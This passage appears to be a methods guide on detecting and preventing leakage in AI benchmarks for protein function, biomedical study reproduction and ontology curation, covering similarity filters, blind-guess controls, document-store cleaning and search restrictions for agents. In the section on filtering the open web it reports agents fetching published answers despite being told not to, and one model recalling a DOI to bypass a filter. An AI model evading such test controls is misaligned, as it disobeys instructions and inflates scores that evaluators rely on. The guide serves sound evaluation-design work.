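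The filter didn't cover the test set of the GO-GPT benchmark, because Lu and colleagues created the filter before deciding to use that benchmark. They also gave RumiFold a final round of training on each benchmark's own data, without filtering for similarity again. In one case study, on the human protein TMEM68, they had removed the protein's relatives from the earlier stage, but the final training data included the cow's version, which is 93% identical. Its labels didn't give the function in question.

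Lu and colleagues dealt with this by reporting results separately for proteins with less than 50% identity to any training protein. The scores are a version of F1 for predicting Gene Ontology terms:

| System | All test proteins | Below 50% identity |
|---|---|---|
| RumiFold | 0.683 | 0.508 |
| GO-GPT v2 | 0.666 | 0.511 |
| RumiFold-Struct with a classifier | 0.657 | 0.521 |
| BioReason-Pro | 0.655 | 0.496 |

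RumiFold came first overall but third on the less familiar proteins. The differences in the last column are small, so that ranking may not be reliable, but RumiFold's overall lead clearly doesn't extend to these proteins.

Filtering the sequences also doesn't ensure that the answers are new. In another benchmark, Prot2Text, the model writes a description of a protein's function. The training and test proteins are separated at 40% sequence identity, yet the correct descriptions for 2,140 of the 4,203 test proteins also appear in the training data. Different proteins can have the same function, and curators often describe them in the same words.

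Lu and colleagues tested a simple baseline that gave each test protein the description of its nearest neighbour in the training data. It scored 42.9 on BLEU-4, which measures shared phrases of up to four words. Prot2Text-V2, a model trained for the task and using the same protein representations, scored 39.0. On proteins whose descriptions were not in the training data, Prot2Text-V2's score fell to 15.9.

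Ontology terms have no sequences, but a tester can run a comparable baseline that predicts a new term's parent by copying the parent of the most similar existing term. To predict a definition, the baseline can copy that term's definition and substitute the new term's name. If a language model scores no better than this baseline, the score gives little reason to use the model.

It is better to group the terms by their similarity to existing ones and report a score for each group than to remove every term with a close relative. Editors often add terms that follow an existing pattern, so a test without such terms would not resemble their work.

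### Guessing from the question alone

A model can sometimes infer the answer from the question alone. *BioStudyBench* tests whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of biomedical studies by analysing public data. While building it, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol questions from 2,131 papers published after its training cutoff. Without data or tools, the model had to guess the direction of the main effect and whether it was statistically significant.

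| Papers | Findings guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Significant finding | 83% of 1,673 |
| No significant finding | 16% of 101 |
| Significant finding that the model said it didn't know | 81% of 1,399 |
| Significant finding that the model was unsure it knew | 95% of 274 |

Recall is unlikely to explain most of this. If some of the papers had been in the training data, the model should have done better on the earliest ones, but its success with significant findings was similar for papers from July (85%), August (82%) and September (83%).

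The model seems instead to have used general knowledge and patterns in scientific publishing. Researchers tend to study links they have reason to expect, and papers more often report an effect than the lack of one. The model predicted a significant effect for 61% of the studies that found none. One study in the benchmark examined whether magnesium in the blood is related to depression. It found no clear association, though a reader might expect more magnesium to go with less depression.

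The 83% is therefore easy to misread. Significant findings made up 94% of the papers in the first two rows, so the model's overall accuracy on those papers was 79%. If half of the papers had found no effect, the same success rates would give an overall accuracy of about 50%.

Success also varied by subject. The model correctly guessed 87% of the significant findings from NHANES, a heavily used US health survey, compared with 62% of those from genetic association studies. Li and colleagues suggest that the genetic findings are harder to guess because the studies' methods and data vary more.

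They used these guesses to select questions for the benchmark, giving lower priority to findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted. This makes the test harder to pass by guessing, but it can also distort comparisons between developers. The selection favours questions that GPT-6 Sol got wrong, and other models from the same developer may make similar mistakes. Their scores without data could then look lower than those of other developers' models.

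### Scoring a model with the evidence withheld

Blind guesses can serve as a control in any test with an identifiable piece of evidence. The tester runs each question with and without the evidence and reports both scores. The gain from the evidence is *s* − *b*, where *s* is the score with the evidence and *b* is the score without it.

The gain alone can favour a model that knows little, because it has more room to improve. The tester should also report the share of errors that the evidence corrects:

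(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This assumes that the evidence never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the invented example below, the second model gains more, but the first makes slightly better use of the evidence.

| Model | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 83% |
| Second | 10% | 80% | 70 points | 78% |

Li and colleagues ran all their benchmark tasks with and without access to data and tools, and found that access raised scores by 32 to 55 points, depending on the model.

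In an ontology test, the name is part of the question, so the tester can't withhold everything. But the other fields can be added one at a time. For a definition, useful versions of the prompt would be:

| What the model sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Name only | how much the model can recall or infer from the name |
| Name and relationships | what the relationships add |
| Name, relationships and retrieved examples | what similar terms add |
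| Name and another term's relationships | whether the model relies on the name or the relationships |

A high score on the first version doesn't prove leakage, because the name may be obvious. Running the same version on old terms with equally descriptive names helps show whether recall plays a part.

The last version falsifies the evidence instead of withholding it, which keeps the prompt's format the same. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) used a similar control on BioReason-Pro, which predicts a protein's functions from a numerical representation of its sequence and from text that includes another program's predictions of its function. Their test included 91 proteins that gained annotations after the model's release.

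When Fang and colleagues shuffled the sequence but left the text alone, the score hardly changed (0.685 and 0.682). When they combined one protein's text predictions with another protein's sequence, the model followed the text predictions in 99.7% of cases. The 91 proteins would have passed a date check, but a good score on them would still have been poor evidence that the model could infer function from the sequence representation.

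Fang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representation and could predict the functions, so BioReason-Pro wasn't using information it had. The control can also detect models that do use their input. ChatNT, which answers questions about DNA, identified one kind of genetic signal with 98.8% accuracy on real sequences and 50.2% on shuffled ones, which is no better than guessing.

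## Answers a model can look up during the test

Selecting entries by date limits what a model could have learned in training, but the model may still be able to look up the answers during the test because every entry is already public. If it finds 30% of the answers by searching and correctly infers half of the rest, it scores 65%, the same as if it had memorized that 30%. This can happen even if every entry is newer than the model's training cutoff.

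The right safeguard depends on how the model searches. A closed document store contains only what the tester puts in it, so the tester can remove the answers from it before the test. An agent, meaning a model that chooses and runs its own searches, may reach pages that nobody has checked, so the tester has to restrict the agent's tools and examine what they return.

### Cleaning a closed document store

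Deleting the test entries from the store is not enough, because other entries repeat their content. This happened in FB15k, a 2013 benchmark in which programs had to predict missing links in data from the general knowledge base Freebase. Freebase recorded many facts in both directions, for example as a film's director and as a director's film, so one direction often landed in the training data and the other in the test. Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen built a replacement without the redundant relations in 2015. Tim Dettmers and colleagues later showed that a simple rule for reversing known links could match the best programs on the original benchmark.

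Ontologies repeat information in similar ways. If "mitral cell" were a test term, its content could remain in several places after its entry was removed. The definition source below is real, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Where content remains | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse relationship | an anatomy entry that lists mitral cells among the parts of a layer | the cell's location |
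| Child term | a narrower cell type defined as "a mitral cell that…" | the cell's features and place in the hierarchy |
| Cross-reference or definition source | MP:0009954, abnormal mitral cell morphology | possibly the wording of the definition |
| Imported copy | the same entry inside another ontology's file | everything |

Older terms can list a new test term as their parent because editors sometimes insert a new grouping term above existing ones.

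One leftover copy matters more in a document store than in training data. A model may not memorize a text it saw once, but a search tool ranks documents by similarity, so a near-copy of the answer is likely to come first. DRAGON-AI builds its search index from each entry's name, definition and relationships. It also re-ranks the results for variety, which can bring in entries from other ontologies. Toro and colleagues give the example of a search for "hydroxyprolinuria" that brings in the entry for hydroxyproline from ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals. Removing a test term from its own ontology would not remove copies in other ontologies that the system searches.

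Toro and colleagues held the test terms out of each core ontology, but they don't describe removing references to those terms from the remaining entries. Their method, DRAGON-AI, is part of a set of curation tools called CurateGPT. A page of the Monarch Initiative's CurateGPT documentation, *curategpt.evaluation package*, lists a function that splits a collection into training and test sets. Its options include the size of each set and the fields to predict, but none for deleting mentions of test entries elsewhere. Some references to test terms may therefore have stayed in the core, and their effect on the scores is unknown.

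To clean a store, a tester should:

1. Delete the test entries, their older versions and any copies in other ontologies.
2. Delete every relationship in the remaining entries that points to a test entry.
3. Search the remaining text for each test entry's code, name and synonyms, and for runs of about eight words from its definition.
4. Rebuild the search index, which may still contain the deleted text.
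5. Search the new index with each test entry's name, then with its correct answer, and read the top ten results.

The last step is the most useful because it uses the same search tool as the test. Entries for similar terms should stay, such as the one for "cystathioninuria" when the test term is "hydroxyprolinuria".

An easier option is to fill the store from the last release before any of the test entries existed, since that release can't contain links to them. But it also lacks any parents that editors added together with the test entries, so the tester should count how many correct answers are missing.

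### DRAGON-AI and the curators' request threads

Besides entries, DRAGON-AI can search the public GitHub threads in which people request new terms and editors discuss them. Toro and colleagues tried this with two models and three ontologies. They indexed 2,121 threads for the Cell Ontology, 2,300 for Uberon and 1,436 for the Environment Ontology. Human evaluators then graded the definitions from 1 to 5, as in the main test:

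| Author of the definition | Accuracy | Accuracy with threads | Overall | Overall with threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.07 | 4.18 | 3.63 | 3.72 |
| Human curators | 4.44 | – | 4.16 | – |

With the threads, GPT-4 closed half of its accuracy gap with the curators. The improvements in accuracy and overall score were statistically significant. In the preprint, Toro and colleagues had reported a similar gain for GPT-4, from 3.97 to 4.19.

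A request for a new term can contain the answer, as the one for "liver-resident natural killer cell" did. That term is now in the Cell Ontology as CL:4047101, according to celltype.info's *Resident NK* page. There is no evidence that it was a test term, but any test term that began as a request could have a similar thread. People who want a set of related terms can link a spreadsheet of them, according to the Cell Ontology page on GitHub, so a single thread can cover many terms.

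Requests for test terms probably stayed in the indexed threads. Toro and colleagues say that they indexed the threads "without any specialized pre-processing", and they don't mention removing these requests. The example command in the software's guide, Monarch Initiative's *CurateGPT*, loads Uberon's threads by naming the whole repository. The evaluation documentation has a setting for additional collections but describes no filter for them. However, the study's own scripts could have removed the requests before the test.

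Copying could explain the whole gain. If each copied definition earned the curators' average of 4.44 and all others stayed at 4.04, GPT-4 would reach 4.24 by copying half of the definitions. But it could also reach that average by improving every definition slightly, if the threads explained how editors think about related terms.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on the tool's purpose. Editors typically work through requests one at a time, so a tool that helps them should read the request. Hiding it would test the model on a harder job than it would do in practice. But a person who requests a term and proposes a definition has already done much of the work. A good score may only show that the model can find and tidy that person's text.

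Whether a text is a fair input depends partly on when it was written. The original request is fair for a tool that processes requests, because an editor has it from the start. However, a score that depends on the request is poor evidence that a model could define a term nobody has described. Later comments are leakage even in a realistic test, because they may include the wording that the editors finally agreed on, which did not exist when the work began.

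A tester could separate these effects by running the same terms with different versions of the store:

| Threads in the store | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| None | the baseline |
| All except those about the test terms | whether discussions of related terms help |
| Those plus the original requests, with proposed answers deleted | whether the requester's notes help |
| Those plus the complete original requests | how much the proposed answers add |

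The evaluators should also grade the requesters' definitions as written. If those score 4.3 and the model scores 4.24 after reading them, an editor would do better to use the requester's definition unchanged.

### How BioStudyBench restricts an agent's search

Agents need access to more information than a small store can provide, and few testers have controlled that access. Li and colleagues compared eight benchmarks for scientific data analysis and synthesis, including their own BioStudyBench, and found that only two restrict searches by date.

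BioStudyBench has 25 tasks, each based on a biomedical paper that first appeared between July and September 2026. The latest developer-reported cutoff among the eight models tested was June 2026. An agent receives a neutral question and the name of a public data source, but no files. It has to download the data, work out what the variables mean, choose a statistical method and report its results in a fixed format. It has up to 300 turns and 90 minutes.

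A program scores the answer. The agent passes if its main estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent has to match its direction and statistical significance.

Li and colleagues did not simply turn off searching, because agents need earlier papers to learn how researchers define variables and handle a dataset. They used several controls instead:

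- **Date limits.** The literature and dataset tools request only records from before the cutoff, then check the date of each record that comes back. They also remove links to later papers that cite a record.
- **Blocked identifiers.** For each task, the tools block the source paper's DOI (a permanent code for a publication), its PubMed and PubMed Central codes, and its publisher's web addresses.
- **Restricted connections.** General web search is off, and the agent's own programs can reach only approved sites for data and software.
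- **Separate storage.** The paper's findings are stored outside the computing environment in which the agent works.
- **An audit after each run.** A program looks up every identifier that the agent encountered or cited from memory and flags any publication that first appeared after the cutoff.

The second date check is there because databases may give 1 January when they don't know the month or day. A paper from September 2026 could then be dated 1 January 2026 and pass a June limit. The cautious reading of an incomplete date is 1 January when choosing test entries but 31 December when filtering search results, because the tester wants to exclude any result that might be too new.

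Across 17,429 calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. If those records are typical, the true share with late dates is probably below 0.04%. This is good evidence that the date filter worked as designed, but the audit checked only dates. An earlier conference abstract could still report the same finding, or a page on an approved data site could summarise it. The audit also relies on dates from Europe PMC and Crossref, which the search tools cover too, so an error there could affect both the filter and the audit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions can't guarantee that every source is free of answers.

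They ran each task three times with data and tools, and three times with neither:

| Model | Without data or tools | With data and tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 47 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 51 |
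| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32 |

The top three can't be ranked, because the difference between 94.7% and 93.3% is one run out of 75. With only 25 different tasks, the 95% interval for a score of 94.7% runs from about 79% to 99%.

The scores without data are high partly because many findings are easy to guess, as GPT-6 Sol's blind guesses on the wider pool of papers showed. The scores also show no benefit from a later training cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data ran about two months later than GPT-6 Astra's, scored slightly lower.

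The large gains show that access to the data and literature tools mattered, but not which of them mattered. The agents received both together, so an answer they found in a paper would raise the score as much as one they calculated. A third set of runs, with the literature tools but no data, would separate the effect of searching from that of calculating. If each agent scored about the same in those runs as it did without data or tools, searching alone would explain little of the gain.

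Some individual runs are more informative than the averages. In the task on magnesium and depression, the paper reports an odds ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.03. GLM 5.3 reported 0.922, with an interval from 0.828 to 1.025. The same analysis of the same data should give nearly the same numbers, so a close match is not suspicious in itself. The extra decimal places suggest a calculation, which the agent's code could confirm. (GLM still failed the task, because it recorded a negative association in the answer form after concluding in its report that there was none.)

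In another task, the paper found that administration made up a median of 17.9% of costs at non-profit hospitals. GLM answered 20.42% because it used a different column of the accounts. An agent that had found the paper would probably have answered 17.9%.

### Filtering the open web

Telling an agent not to look up the answer does not reliably stop it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked agents medical questions taken from Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies. The agents were meant to find the studies and write their own conclusions. With open access to the web, they retrieved the published Cochrane conclusions even when told not to.

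Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest cutoff among the models in their main test. They broke each conclusion into single facts and calculated an F1 score from the facts that the agent got right and those it missed. They then repeated the test with a filter, which removed:

- search results from Cochrane's own sites
- search results whose titles contained "cochrane" or matched the title of a Cochrane review
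- search results newer than the review in question
- web page content that contained "cochrane" or the review's title

| System | No tools | Open search | Filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
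| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

The filter lowered every system's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from open search and lost 0.085 of that with the filter on, so nearly all the benefit of searching came from material the filter removed. Newer models do better, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 with filtered search.

The drop reflects more than leakage. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with filtered search than with no tools. Losing access to the answers can't explain this, since the models couldn't look them up without tools either. The search results may have distracted the models, or the filter may have removed useful evidence along with the answers.

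A low score also doesn't show that an agent never saw the answer, because an agent can retrieve the right page and still summarise it badly. Submitting the Cochrane conclusions would score about 0.95, far more than any system with open search scored. Google AI Overview, which could reach the published reviews, scored 0.384.

Jung and colleagues checked the filter by hand on 150 tool outputs, half of which it had caught. On average, 93.3% of the outputs it caught contained leaked material, and it caught 97.2% of the outputs that contained any. It removed every copy of the target reviews in the sample. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

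Even a filter that misses few leaks can expose an agent to one over a long run. The published rates imply that about two of the 75 outputs that passed the filter (2.7%) still contained leaked material. If the risk is independent for each output, an agent that reads ten of them has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak. BioStudyBench's agents took up to 117 turns per task on average, so a filter with the same miss rate would protect them poorly.

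Agents also find routes to the answer that the tester did not foresee. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's DOI from its training and used the page-reading tool to request the article from Europe PMC, which the filter did not cover. Jung and colleagues blocked that route after noticing it. Keeping the DOI out of the prompt would not have helped, because the model supplied it from memory. A filter can also miss earlier versions of a review, which can have different titles but much the same conclusion. Merged or renamed ontology entries could pass a filter for the same reason.

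An approved list of sites, as in BioStudyBench, is safer than a filter on the open web because it blocks new routes to the answers unless the tester has allowed them. Searching the open web is closer to how people use these agents, but a tester who needs it should expect to keep repairing the filter. For a knowledge base, a frozen copy of earlier releases and papers is usually best. The tester can check the copy for answers before the test begins, then let the agent search it freely.

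### What to log and report

A final answer rarely shows where it came from, so the tester needs a record of each run. The record should include:

- every search, web request and command, in order, with the time
- the identifier, date and full text of everything that came back
- anything the filter removed, and the rule that removed it
- the code the agent ran and its output
- the exact versions of the model, the tools and the document store

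The tester should save the full text of the pages as well as the links, because web pages change and the full text can be searched for the answer after the run. For a definition, the tester should search for the term's name together with long runs of matching words. For a relationship, the tester should search for the term and its parent in the same passage, because the parent's name alone will appear in many harmless places.

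The order of events then helps to classify each correct answer:

| What the record shows | How to count the answer |
|---|---|
| The answer appears in a retrieved text before the agent gives it | looked up |
| The agent's code produces the answer, and no earlier text contains it | worked out |
| The agent requests the source by an identifier it recalled | looked up, with help from training |
| The answer appears in neither the retrieved texts nor the code's output | recalled or inferred |

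If an agent sees the answer and then calculates it properly, evaluators can't tell from the record whether it would have succeeded without seeing it. Counting such answers as looked up is the cautious choice.

The tester should report scores with and without the runs in which the retrieved text contained the answer. Suppose this happens in 30 of 200 runs, and the agent gets 27 of those right and 102 of the other 170. The overall score is 64.5%, and the score without the 30 runs is 60%. The 60% may be too low, because answers that are easy to find may belong to well-known entries that are also easier to infer. Repeating the 30 tasks with the source blocked would give a better comparison.

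Readers also need to know the date limit, how incomplete dates were handled, which sites were allowed, and the results of a hand check on outputs that passed the filter. The report should give the average number of outputs per run beside the miss rate, because together they determine how often an agent sees a leak.

Publishing the records lets other researchers check the classification, but it also puts the questions and answers online together. The tester can instead release the records encrypted or on request, and publish a few complete examples from tasks that will not be reused.
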